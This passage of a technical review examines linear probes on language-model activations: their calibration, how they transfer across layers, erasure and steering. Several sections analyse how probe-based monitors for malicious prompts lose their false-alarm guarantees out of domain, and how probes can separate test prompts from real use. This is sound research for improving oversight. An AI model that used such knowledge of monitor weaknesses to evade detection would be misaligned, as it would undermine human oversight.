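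The harm can be much greater for a monitor with a fixed limit on false alarms. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a probe and a threshold in each of 20 domains and tested them in all the others. Mean AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. Thresholds set for 5% false alarms in their own domain gave a median false-alarm rate of 7% in other domains, but in the worst twentieth of domain pairs the rate was at least 26%. Platt scaling did not solve this, since a mapping with an ECE of 0.023 in its own domain had an ECE of 0.156 in others.

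*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false-alarm rate on new harmless prompts. Developers often set thresholds on curated instruction datasets, which can differ a lot from what people type into a chatbot. The default threshold of 0.5 can also be a poor choice. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training. The best single threshold for the pooled results was 0.01, which gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at 0.5.

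### From 99.4% to 0.0%

A shifted threshold could explain a result from Wang and colleagues. They trained probes on Alpaca's harmless instructions and one collection of malicious prompts, then applied them to three collections left out of training. The table shows the percentage of prompts that four of these probes classified correctly.

| Model and malicious training data | Same collections | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all malicious) | AdvBench (all malicious) |
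|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

Wang and colleagues took this collapse as a sign that the probes had learned superficial patterns. But each new collection contains only one class, and the threshold was fixed in training, so each accuracy is just the share of prompts on one side of that threshold. An accuracy of 0.0% on HarmBench means that every prompt scored below it. The probe may have lost the ranking, scoring these prompts lower than nearly all harmless ones. Or the prompts may have scored just below the threshold but above most harmless ones, in which case a lower threshold would have caught them.

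Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, but we can bound it from their figures. If a probe flags a share d of the malicious prompts and a share f of the harmless ones, the AUROC must lie between d(1 − f) and 1 − f(1 − d). In the first row, where HarmBench supplies the malicious prompts and Dolly the harmless ones, the range is 0 to 0.898. The ranking could therefore have been anything from completely reversed to fairly good, but not perfect, because the 10.2% of Dolly prompts that the probe flagged all scored above every HarmBench prompt.

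The table rules out the simplest kind of shift, in which every score moves down by the same amount. The probe would then have flagged fewer harmless prompts than before, but it flagged 10.2% of Dolly after making almost no errors on Alpaca.

Computing the frozen probe's AUROC on HarmBench and Dolly together would show how well its scores separate the two sets of prompts. If the AUROC is high, a threshold chosen on some of these prompts should work on the rest. If it is near 0.5, no threshold would help, and refitting the probe would show whether another direction works. A dataset with both classes from the same source would be a better test, because a high AUROC on HarmBench and Dolly might reflect their different styles.

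Schwarz's frozen probes ranked the requests in his matched harmful and harmless pairs much less accurately than those in the broad test set. When he chose new thresholds on some labelled pairs and tested them on others, the error was still 0.23 to 0.33, so an outdated threshold was not the main problem there.

### When positives are rare

Even if a threshold's error rates stay the same, most of its flags can be wrong when positives become rarer. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of malicious prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless prompts, it flags 900 malicious prompts and 10 harmless ones, so 98.9% of its flags are correct. In 100,000 prompts from real traffic, of which one in a thousand is malicious, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious prompts and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 8.3% of its flags are correct. For at least half of its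 flags to be correct, it would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of harmless prompts while still detecting 90% of malicious ones.

The probabilities are out of date too, but there is an exact correction if the new base rate is known. Let π be the share of positives in the data on which the probe was calibrated, and π′ the share in the new data. Then

ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = ln[p/(1 − p)] + ln[π′/(1 − π′)] − ln[π/(1 − π)]

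The correction adds the same constant to every log-odds score, so AUROC stays the same. If π was one half and π′ is one in a thousand, the constant is −6.9:

| Probability at a base rate of 1/2 | Corrected probability at a base rate of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 |

Correcting the probabilities for a new proportion of positives works only if the original probabilities were calibrated and the new positives and negatives resemble the old ones. Mishra and colleagues' tests paired every correct answer with a wrong one, so half the answers were correct. Even if a probe were perfectly calibrated on those tests, its probabilities would need correcting for a medical assistant that is usually right.

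### Probes and stated confidence

A language model can also state its confidence in an answer, and several studies from 2026 found that probes were better calibrated than these statements. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's answers to trivia questions were correct, then applied it unchanged to three other sets of factual questions. The table shows their results for Qwen3 14B. For comparison, the last column gives the Brier score of always predicting the share of correct answers.

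| Questions | Correct answers | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | Brier, probe | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training domain) | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.081 | 0.198 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.097 | 0.196 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.177 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

The probe did far better than stated confidence on every set. But on SimpleQA, where about 7% of answers were correct, predicting 7% for every answer would have earned a better Brier score than the probe did. The training set-up may explain much of the difference from Mishra and colleagues' raw scores. Xi and colleagues trained on about 10,000 answers and chose a heavy penalty on large weights, which keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

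The base-rate correction can make a probe's scores less accurate if they already reflect the new base rate. On EntityQuestions, the share of correct answers fell from 73% to 27%, but the probe's scores fell with it and stayed calibrated, so adding a constant for the new base rate would have made them too low.

Rescaling the stated confidence was less effective. Isotonic regression fitted on TriviaQA lowered the ECE from 0.178 to 0.013 on that set, but only from 0.542 to 0.274 on average across the other three.

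On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the trivia probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. The model's accuracy had risen from 73% to 94%, yet the average probe score can have been no more than 0.66, because only 5.6% of the answers were wrong and so nearly all of the error must come from scores that were too low. The probe thus gave lower probabilities to a set of answers that were more often correct, which the change in base rate alone can't explain. Stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.045 but an AUROC of 0.638. Its ECE was low because a model that is nearly always confident looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right.

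Probes also did better in other comparisons, by varying amounts. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were correct only 70% of the time. A probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. On one source of questions outside the training data, the probe's ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence.

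Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested five open models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. After the models had answered, the probes' ECE was lower than that of stated confidence by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on maths. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its ECE on factual questions from 0.104 to 0.331, as one would expect if overfitting causes overconfidence. Kale also trained probes on activations from before the answer. When he tested them on a new dataset from the same domain, their mean ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.35 or so for the confidence that the models stated at that stage. (He chose the questions so that neither correct nor wrong answers made up more than 65%, so all these figures apply to an artificial base rate.)

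### Good calibration on the wrong property

A probe can show that a property is linearly recoverable even if its probabilities are badly off, because its scores only need to rank new examples better than the baseline does. Calibration matters for using the scores, for example to decide which answers a person should check. Good calibration doesn't show which property the probe detects.

In the earlier set of 1,000 prompts, 90% of the multiple-choice questions were tests and 90% of the free-form prompts were ordinary use. A probe that detects only the format can be perfectly calibrated on that set by outputting 0.9 for multiple choice and 0.1 for free-form. On a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of format and purpose, half of the prompts in each format are tests, so the probe's ECE rises to 0.4.

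Xi and colleagues found a less obvious case with multiple-choice questions. Their probe on Qwen3 14B had an ECE of 0.030 overall. They asked each question with its options in four different orders. On some questions, the model's usual answer was the same wrong one in all four orders. Only 4% of the answers to these questions were correct, but the probe gave them an average probability of 0.67. Any imperfect probe looks overconfident on answers selected for being wrong. But the probe gave a lower average probability, 0.57, to questions on which the model's choice changed with the order, even though 42% of those answers were correct. Its score therefore seems to depend partly on how consistently the model chooses the same answer, and consistent answers are usually correct.

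The same probe design was also weak at comparing answers to one factual question. For Qwen, its AUROC was 0.948 across TriviaQA but only 0.650 among answers to the same question. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers worked about as well as choosing the most common one. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mostly distinguishes questions the model can answer from questions it can't.

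## Does the same direction work at other layers?

Most of the probes described so far use a single layer, often the one where a probe scored best. Researchers find that layer by fitting a separate probe at every layer and plotting the scores against depth. The plot shows where a property is linearly recoverable, but not whether the layers share a direction.

A transfer matrix can show whether a probe's direction also works at other layers. Researchers freeze the probe trained at each layer and score it at every layer, with one row per training layer and one column per test layer. The diagonal is the layer curve, which scores each probe at its own layer. For a model with 40 layers, the matrix has 40 scores on the diagonal and 1,560 off it, all from the same 40 probes.

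### One curve, several matrices

Neuroscientists use this method on brain recordings, with moments in time in place of layers. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, call it temporal generalisation. In their simulations, three kinds of brain activity looked identical when they trained a new classifier at each moment, but had clearly different matrices. An idealised version with three layers shows why:

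| How the model represents the property | Layer curve (AUROC) | Layer 1 probe at layers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction throughout | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| New direction at each layer | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| First direction returns at layer 3 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 |

Real recordings contain more than one of these patterns. When an odd sound follows several identical ones, classifiers can detect it from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after it starts, but each works only briefly, so the brain seems to pass through a series of different states. During the later response to a rare melody, classifiers trained at any moment work at all the others, which gives a square matrix. King and Dehaene also describe classifiers that score below chance at other times, as they would if a pattern came back with its sign reversed. They prefer AUROC to accuracy for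 these matrices because a classifier tested at another moment may put every example in the same class.

### What the residual stream predicts

A frozen probe has a reasonable chance of working at another layer of a transformer because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The stream at a later layer m is the stream at layer l plus all the updates in between:

r(m) = r(l) + Δ(l) + … + Δ(m−1)

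The score of a probe trained at layer l is therefore

w·r(m) + b = [w·r(l) + b] + w·[Δ(l) + … + Δ(m−1)]

The first bracket is the old score. The second term is the projection of the updates on w, which is a single number for each example. Any part of the updates at right angles to w has no effect on the score. In 4,096 dimensions, an update in a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along w, so the layers can make large updates with little effect on the probe's score.

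If the updates' projection on w is the same for every example, it is a common offset, which can ruin the threshold but leaves the ranking intact. If it varies for reasons unrelated to the label, it adds noise. If it depends on the label, it can strengthen the old signal, cancel it or reverse it. When the scores in each class are roughly normal with standard deviation s, and the class averages are d apart,

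AUROC = Φ(d / (s√2))

With d = 2 and s = 1, the AUROC is 0.92. If updates add independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 along w, s rises to √5 and the AUROC falls to 0.74, even though the class averages are as far apart as before.

The six statements from the first example show the effects of an offset, a rescaling and a rotation. The probe is x − 1.5, where x is the first coordinate, and it classifies all six correctly at its own layer. The table shows its scores at a later layer, with each change applied separately.

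| Change | True A, B, C | False D, E, F | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Offset of 3 on x | 3.50, 3.50, 3.50 | 2.50, 2.50, 2.50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| All coordinates halved | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 30° rotation into an empty third coordinate | 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 | −0.63, −0.63, −0.63 | 100% | 1.0 |
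| 30° rotation into the second coordinate | 0.23, −0.77, −1.77 | −0.13, −0.63, −2.63 | 67% | 0.56 |

A refitted probe would get an AUROC of 1.0 in every row. The two rotations have the same angle, but only the last harms the frozen probe, because it mixes in a coordinate along which the statements vary a lot. So the angle alone doesn't determine how well a probe transfers.

We can easily correct for the offset and the rescaling, without new labels, by dropping b and subtracting each layer's average activation before scoring. The probe then classifies all six statements correctly in both rows. Offsets are a realistic worry because, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, a layer's updates may be far from zero on average, and the network can come to rely on their sum as a constant.

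### Two blocks in Gemma

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, computed a layer curve, the similarity of the directions and a transfer matrix for the same property. They repeatedly asked Gemma 3 27B which of two tasks it would rather do, and turned its choices into a preference score for each task. They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activation at the end of the user's message, and measured success by the correlation r between predicted and actual scores on held-out tasks. Like AUROC, r doesn't change if every prediction shifts by the same amount.

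r changed smoothly across layers. It was already about 0.6 at layer 2 of 62, rose through the first half of the network to a plateau at layers 26 to 35, with a peak of 0.825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly. The curve gives no sign that the direction changes between layers.

The other two measurements show that it does. Directions from layers 29 to 59 had cosine similarities of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between neighbours. Directions from layers 2 to 17 formed a second, looser group, almost at right angles to the late one. The transfer matrix had a similar structure. A probe from any layer from about 26 onwards predicted preferences well at any other layer in that range, but early probes did poorly on late activations, and vice versa.

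Gilg and colleagues conclude that the preference direction is a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. It would be safer to say that the direction is stable in the second half, because the late block covers a little more than half of the layers and the probes before it also predict preferences.

Another of their experiments shows that a low cosine similarity is, by itself, weak evidence of a change between layers. At layer 32, they removed the probe's direction from the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. Each new direction was orthogonal to the previous ones, yet predictions on held-out tasks of the same kinds barely got worse. So two probes can have a cosine similarity of zero and both work, even at the same layer. The poor transfer between early and late layers is better evidence of a change. Only the first direction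 predicted well on topics left out of training, so a similar test of the early probes could show whether they detect preference or just topics that the model tends to like.

The direction from the late block did generalise to another persona. A probe trained on the model's default assistant persona predicted the preferences of an "evil" persona with r = 0.24, even though the two personas' preferences were negatively correlated (−0.15). However, adding the direction to the activations to change the model's choices worked best at layer 23, before the late block had fully formed, and not at the layer with the best probe.

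### Rotation without loss

Some studies report only cosine similarities between layers, which take less computation than a transfer matrix. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed mean-difference directions for 17 concepts in 29 language models. He divided each model's layers into regions around the peaks in class separation and compared the direction at the start of a region with the direction at its end. The cosine similarity averaged 0.285 across the concepts' main regions. By his measurement, estimation error would lower the similarity only to about 0.97, so it can't explain this result.

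A probe from the start of the region may still work at the end, even if the direction between the class averages has changed. *From Stories to Features* (2026) explains that the difference between two class averages at any layer is their difference in the embeddings plus the differences in what the attention and feed-forward parts of earlier layers wrote. Suppose the difference at an early layer is (1, 0) and later layers add (0, 3.4). The new difference is (1, 3.4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the old one. But the first coordinate hasn't changed, so a frozen probe that reads it works as well as before. Henry's figure therefore fits two accounts, which the scores of frozen probes would distinguish. The model may move the concept to a new direction, or it may add a stronger copy in another direction and leave the first in place.

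The additive account also predicts that the early probe will work better at the late layer than the late probe does at the early layer. The late probe relies mostly on the second coordinate, which contains no information about the label until later layers write it. If that coordinate varies for other reasons at the early layer, the late probe will do poorly there. But transfer can fail in both directions. *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* used temporal generalisation, testing classifiers trained at one moment of an artificial neural network's changing state on other moments. Early classifiers worked only at neighbouring moments, while later ones worked over a wider window but still failed on early states.

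Belrose and colleagues found a different cause of asymmetry in Pythia 12B. For each layer, they trained a linear map, plus a constant, to predict the model's final output from the layer's activation, and then applied each map at the other layers. The resulting loss was usually small, especially between neighbours. Moving a map from layers with two extremely variable dimensions to earlier layers without them caused a larger loss than moving one the other way. Across pairs of layers, the loss tended to be smaller when the covariances of their activations were more similar (rank correlation −0.78). How well a map transfers may therefore depend on the layers' general statistics as well as on how they represent a particular property.

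Some properties have the same format at almost every layer. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the value of a number in ordinary text, using weights constrained to follow sine waves. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a probe trained on one layer worked well at near and distant layers, except the first and last. When they trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the missing layer, accuracy was close to 100% at every intermediate layer in six models. The number probes may have transferred so much more widely than the preference probes because a number's value is already in the text, while the model has to work out a preference.

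### Reading a block boundary

When refitted probes succeed on both sides of a boundary but frozen probes fail across it, the model may have re-encoded the property. Noise can also weaken a frozen probe, as in the case where AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.74. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* notes that, in brain data, a failure to generalise indicates a different format only if the noise is stable. A team can check for added noise by comparing the frozen probe's scores at both layers. If the class averages are as far apart as before but the spread within each class has grown, the old signal is still there. If the averages have converged, the direction no longer carries that signal.

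Alternatively, the early and late probes may detect different properties that agree in the training data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* provides good evidence of this for its early-layer truth probes, which ranked negated statements backwards. In Llama 3.1 8B, the late directions resembled each other more than the early ones did. The researchers also measured how much of the variance related to truth lay along a direction that flips under negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 and 0.1, respectively. By layer 12 both were about 0.33, and in the middle layers the direction that doesn't flip had the larger share. So the boundary between early and late layers seems to mark where the model begins to account for the "not", rather than a change in how it represents truth.

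A transfer matrix built only on affirmative statements couldn't have shown this. A team that finds two blocks should therefore test the probes from both on examples where the likely explanations predict different results, such as negated statements. Training one probe on both blocks together, much as Štefánik and colleagues did across layers, can also reveal a shared direction that neither block's own probe found.

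A probe can transfer well across a block of 30 consecutive layers even if only one of them computed the property, because a signal written once into the residual stream stays there until something overwrites it. A monitor could therefore use the same probe at any layer in a large block, but the transfer doesn't show that every layer in the block processes the property.

### The best of 40 layers

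Reporting only the peak of a layer curve overstates how well a probe works. Suppose a property isn't recoverable anywhere in a model with 40 layers, so the true AUROC is 0.50 at each. With about 185 positive and 185 negative test examples, each measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.03. The highest of 40 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.16 on average, so if the layers' errors were independent, we would expect the best layer to score

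0.50 + 2.16 × 0.03 ≈ 0.565

There would also be a 60% probability that at least one layer scored above 0.56, which is two standard errors above chance for a single layer chosen in advance. A transfer matrix contains more scores, so the highest would be even higher by chance alone, at about 0.60 for 1,560 independent scores.

Real layers give a smaller bias, because neighbouring activations are similar and all the probes use the same test examples. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The best layer then scores about 0.546 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.52 at ρ = 0.9. This bias still matters when a probe beats a text-only classifier by 0.02 or 0.03.

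The remedy is to choose the layer without using the test data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* shows how to do this with few examples. Each of its eight groups of prompts serves once as the test set. To choose a layer for each test group, Tsatsos fitted a mean-difference probe at every layer on six of the other seven groups, scored it on the one left out, and repeated this until each of the seven had been left out once. He picked the layer with the best average score, trained the final probe there on all seven groups, and only then scored it on the test group.

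The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 across turns for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 27 to 45 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Tsatsos therefore repeated the analysis with each model's layer fixed at the median of those chosen. Each group had helped choose the layer in the other seven turns, so this check isn't fully independent of the test data. Since removing one small group of prompts can move the peak by ten layers or more, the curve is probably nearly flat in that range, and the peak's position is weak evidence of where the model represents harmfulness.

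## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A layer curve shows where a probe can read a property, but the model may ignore the property at all of those layers. One indirect test is to compare models. If models use what a probe reads, those with better probe scores should also do better on tasks that depend on it. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tried this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) with 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps".

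Over all the pairs, none of the three probe scores significantly predicted the models' accuracy, and the best accounted for about 5% of the variance. Two of the probes predicted accuracy on matching words like "herself" to the right noun. But a control probe, trained only to recover similarities in word meaning, predicted accuracy on a different task, on irregular word forms. An isolated correlation between a probe's scores and accuracy on one task may therefore have nothing to do with how models represent grammar.

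A model could still rely heavily on grammatical structure and lose points for other reasons. To find out whether a particular model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's activations and see what happens to its output. They can remove the property from the activations (erasure) or push the activations towards one value of the property (steering).

### Deleting one direction

The simplest removal deletes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction. If ŵ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the activation becomes

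h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

and the old probe gives every input the same score. The researcher then runs the rest of the model on h′. People often take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a small example in which deleting what the probe reads doesn't remove the property from the layer. Let y be the property, equal to 1 or −1, and suppose a layer stores it twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, the deletion leaves (0, y), and a refitted probe gets every example right from the second. The model fails after the deletion if later layers also read the first coordinate, even though the layer still contains y. If they read the second instead, the model works as before, despite depending completely on y.

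Jiang tested for this in small models trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far (parity), how deeply the current bracket is nested, and how a series of shuffles rearranges three objects. Each of five architectures was trained four times on each task, which gave 60 models. In 58 of them, a probe refitted after the deletion scored within 0.02 of the original. For a transformer on the bracket task, the score was 1.000 before and after. For Mamba, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention, the parity score went from 0.987 to 0.988.

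The same deletion reduced the transformer's accuracy on brackets by almost a third, while the models lost at most 4.9% on the other two tasks. Neither result shows whether the models needed the property, because the deletion had not removed it. Similarly, each time Gilg and colleagues deleted a preference probe's direction, another direction remained that predicted about as well.

### Amnesic probing

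One remedy is to keep deleting directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, deletes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. (With several labels, each round deletes one direction per label.) In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied INLP to BERT's final activations, just before the model predicts words, and measured how much its predictions worsened. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

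| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after INLP | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
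| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy, because its input included the word it had to predict. A probe can easily read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not lower accuracy. BERT may have used phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. When the words were hidden, as they are in BERT's training, erasing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%. Random deletion lowered it slightly less, to 57.3%.

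The fall to 7.1% is only weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations, because INLP deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting any 738 leaves little to predict words from. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech, so losing the tags could explain the damage. But it recovered only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed other useful information too.

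Jiang used INLP on the small models and on two pretrained models fine-tuned for the tasks, Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M. On parity, erasure removed 0.71 of Pythia's relative accuracy, meaning its lead over chance, and 0.89 of Mamba's. Erasing random subspaces of the same size removed only 0.024 and 0.013. Deleting a single direction had lowered Pythia's accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points at any layer, so the single-direction test would have missed nearly all of the effect.

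The erasure was incomplete, however. Jiang stopped after deleting 256 of the 768 directions, and by then the probes had fallen to chance in only four of the 16 runs on the pretrained models. The size of the deletion was also a problem on brackets, where deleting a random subspace reduced Pythia's performance by 0.42, compared with 0.92 for the probe's subspace. In one of the small Mamba models, 23 deletions reduced parity probes to chance, but the model still solved the task.

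Deleting a random subspace controls for the number of directions deleted, but not for what else the probe's directions encode. After a hundred or more rounds, INLP may well have also removed other information that the task needs.

### Erasure with the smallest change

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed that far fewer deletions are enough. It proved that, for logistic loss or any other convex loss, giving every class the same average activation is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear probe from achieving a lower average loss than a constant guess.

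A linear probe's score for a class's average activation is the average of its scores for that class. With a convex loss, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average score. So the probe can't do better on the real examples than on a dataset that replaces each example with its class average. If the class averages are all equal, the examples in that dataset are identical, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. A probe can improve on the constant when the averages differ, by adding a small weight along the difference.

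The theorem also explains why deleting a probe's direction often fails to erase the property. Let Δ be the difference between two class averages and ŵ the unit vector along the probe's direction. The deletion changes Δ to Δ − (Δ·ŵ)ŵ, which is zero only if ŵ is parallel to Δ. Deleting the direction of Δ itself would therefore erase a two-class property, at least on the data used to compute Δ, but it can remove more than necessary.

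Suppose h = (y + n, n), where n is unrelated to y and has a standard deviation of 2. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels n and leaves y.

| What the researcher removes | What remains | Refitted probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The best probe's direction, (1, −1) | (n + y/2, n + y/2) | 0.64 |
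| The mean-difference direction, (1, 0) | (0, n) | 0.5 |
| The property, by the *LEACE* formula | (n, n) | 0.5 |

Only the last method removes y and leaves n alone in both coordinates. For two classes, the formula is

h′ = h − Δ × [w·(h − μ)] / (w·Δ), with w = Σ⁻¹Δ

where μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula measures the property along w and subtracts it along Δ. Among all linear maps with an added constant that make the class averages equal, this one changes the activations least in mean square.

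This method removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 coarse parts of speech from a layer of BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly recoverable. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. With INLP, erasure did the most damage at layer 6. With the 17-dimension edit, erasure had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

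The same team also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. They started from the first layer and fitted each layer's edit on activations that the earlier edits had already changed. The loss in predicting text rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte in LLaMA 30B, and from 0.62 to 3.20 in Pythia 12B. Random deletions of equal size raised it by at most 0.01. A cruder method, which ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.16 in LLaMA and 4.69 in Pythia, so used alone it would have made parts of speech look more important than they are.

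Even the gentler edit probably did some damage unrelated to parts of speech. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66 on Pythia's text. The edited Pythia had a higher loss, which is hard to explain by the removal of part-of-speech information alone. The random deletions don't rule out such damage, because they leave the model working almost normally.

All these methods remove only the information a linear probe could read. If later layers can use information about the property that is encoded nonlinearly, the model may keep working after a successful erasure.

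### Erasing one property and damaging another

The 1,000 prompts in which most tests were multiple-choice questions show how erasure can affect a correlated property. Suppose the activation is (t, f), where t is 1 for a test and −1 for ordinary use, and f is 1 for multiple choice and −1 for free-form. Erasing format with the *LEACE* formula sets the second coordinate to 0 and changes the first to t − 0.8f:

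| First coordinate after erasure | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.2 (450 prompts) | 1.8 (50 prompts) |
| Ordinary use | −1.8 (50 prompts) | −0.2 (450 prompts) |

Both formats now average 0, so a refitted logistic regression can achieve no lower loss than a constant guess. But format is still perfectly readable among the tests alone. Even over the whole set, the remaining coordinate ranks the formats with an AUROC of 0.81, because the theorem concerns a probe's loss and not its ranking. The edit also moved 900 prompts from 1 or −1 to 0.2 or −0.2, so a little noise could hide whether they are tests. If the model behaves differently after this edit, the cause may be lost information about tests rather than about format.

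He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this. Suppose two binary properties are correlated, and erasing one across the whole dataset leaves any linear trace of the other. The erased property then remains linearly readable within at least one group defined by the other. In chest X-rays, for example, they erased the presence of a chest tube and could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. They also point out that a logistic probe refitted on the data used to fit the eraser gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so the refit check is informative only on new data.

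### Readable layers and sensitive layers

The layer where a probe is most accurate is often not the layer where an intervention has the most effect. In Jiang's fine-tuned Pythia 160M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%, but deleting its direction lowered the model's accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points. In Mamba 130M, deletion lowered accuracy by 46 points at layer 19 and by less than one point at layer 23, where the probe did best. These figures are averages, and results vary a lot between training runs. Because each deletion removed only a single direction, the results show where the model is sensitive to that direction rather than where it needs the property.

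The order is reversed for part of speech in BERT, where probes do best in early layers but erasure does the most damage at layer 11. Both orders make sense, because a signal can stay in the residual stream after the last layer that uses it, and it can be readable long before the model uses it to predict a word.

### Why the best probe is not the best push

Steering adds a vector to the activation, usually a direction multiplied by some strength. Researchers often reuse a probe's direction, but the direction that best distinguishes two classes isn't necessarily the best one for steering.

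A good probe direction w puts the class averages far apart compared with the spread of scores within each class. If Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within a class, w should maximise

(w·Δ)² / (wᵀ Σ_W w)

Substituting w = Σ_W^(−1/2) u turns this into (u·Σ_W^(−1/2) Δ)² / ‖u‖², which is largest when u points along Σ_W^(−1/2) Δ. The best direction is therefore proportional to Σ_W⁻¹Δ, the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance. It is the same as the direction of Δ if, for example, the activations vary equally in every direction within each class.

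Adding independent noise with variance 1 to each coordinate of the earlier activation (y + n, n) gives a variance within a class of 5 in each coordinate, a covariance of 4 between them, and a Δ of (2, 0). The best probe direction is then (5, −4), with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the mean difference. The −4 improves the probe because it cancels most of n. But pushing the activation along (5, −4) also lowers the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the property, and real inputs seldom combine a high first coordinate with a low second one.

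Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured both uses along a family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ adjusts fully for the covariance, and a very large one gives the mean difference. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. To keep the comparison fair, they measured how much each push changed the models' next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences, and compared all directions at the same level of this side effect.

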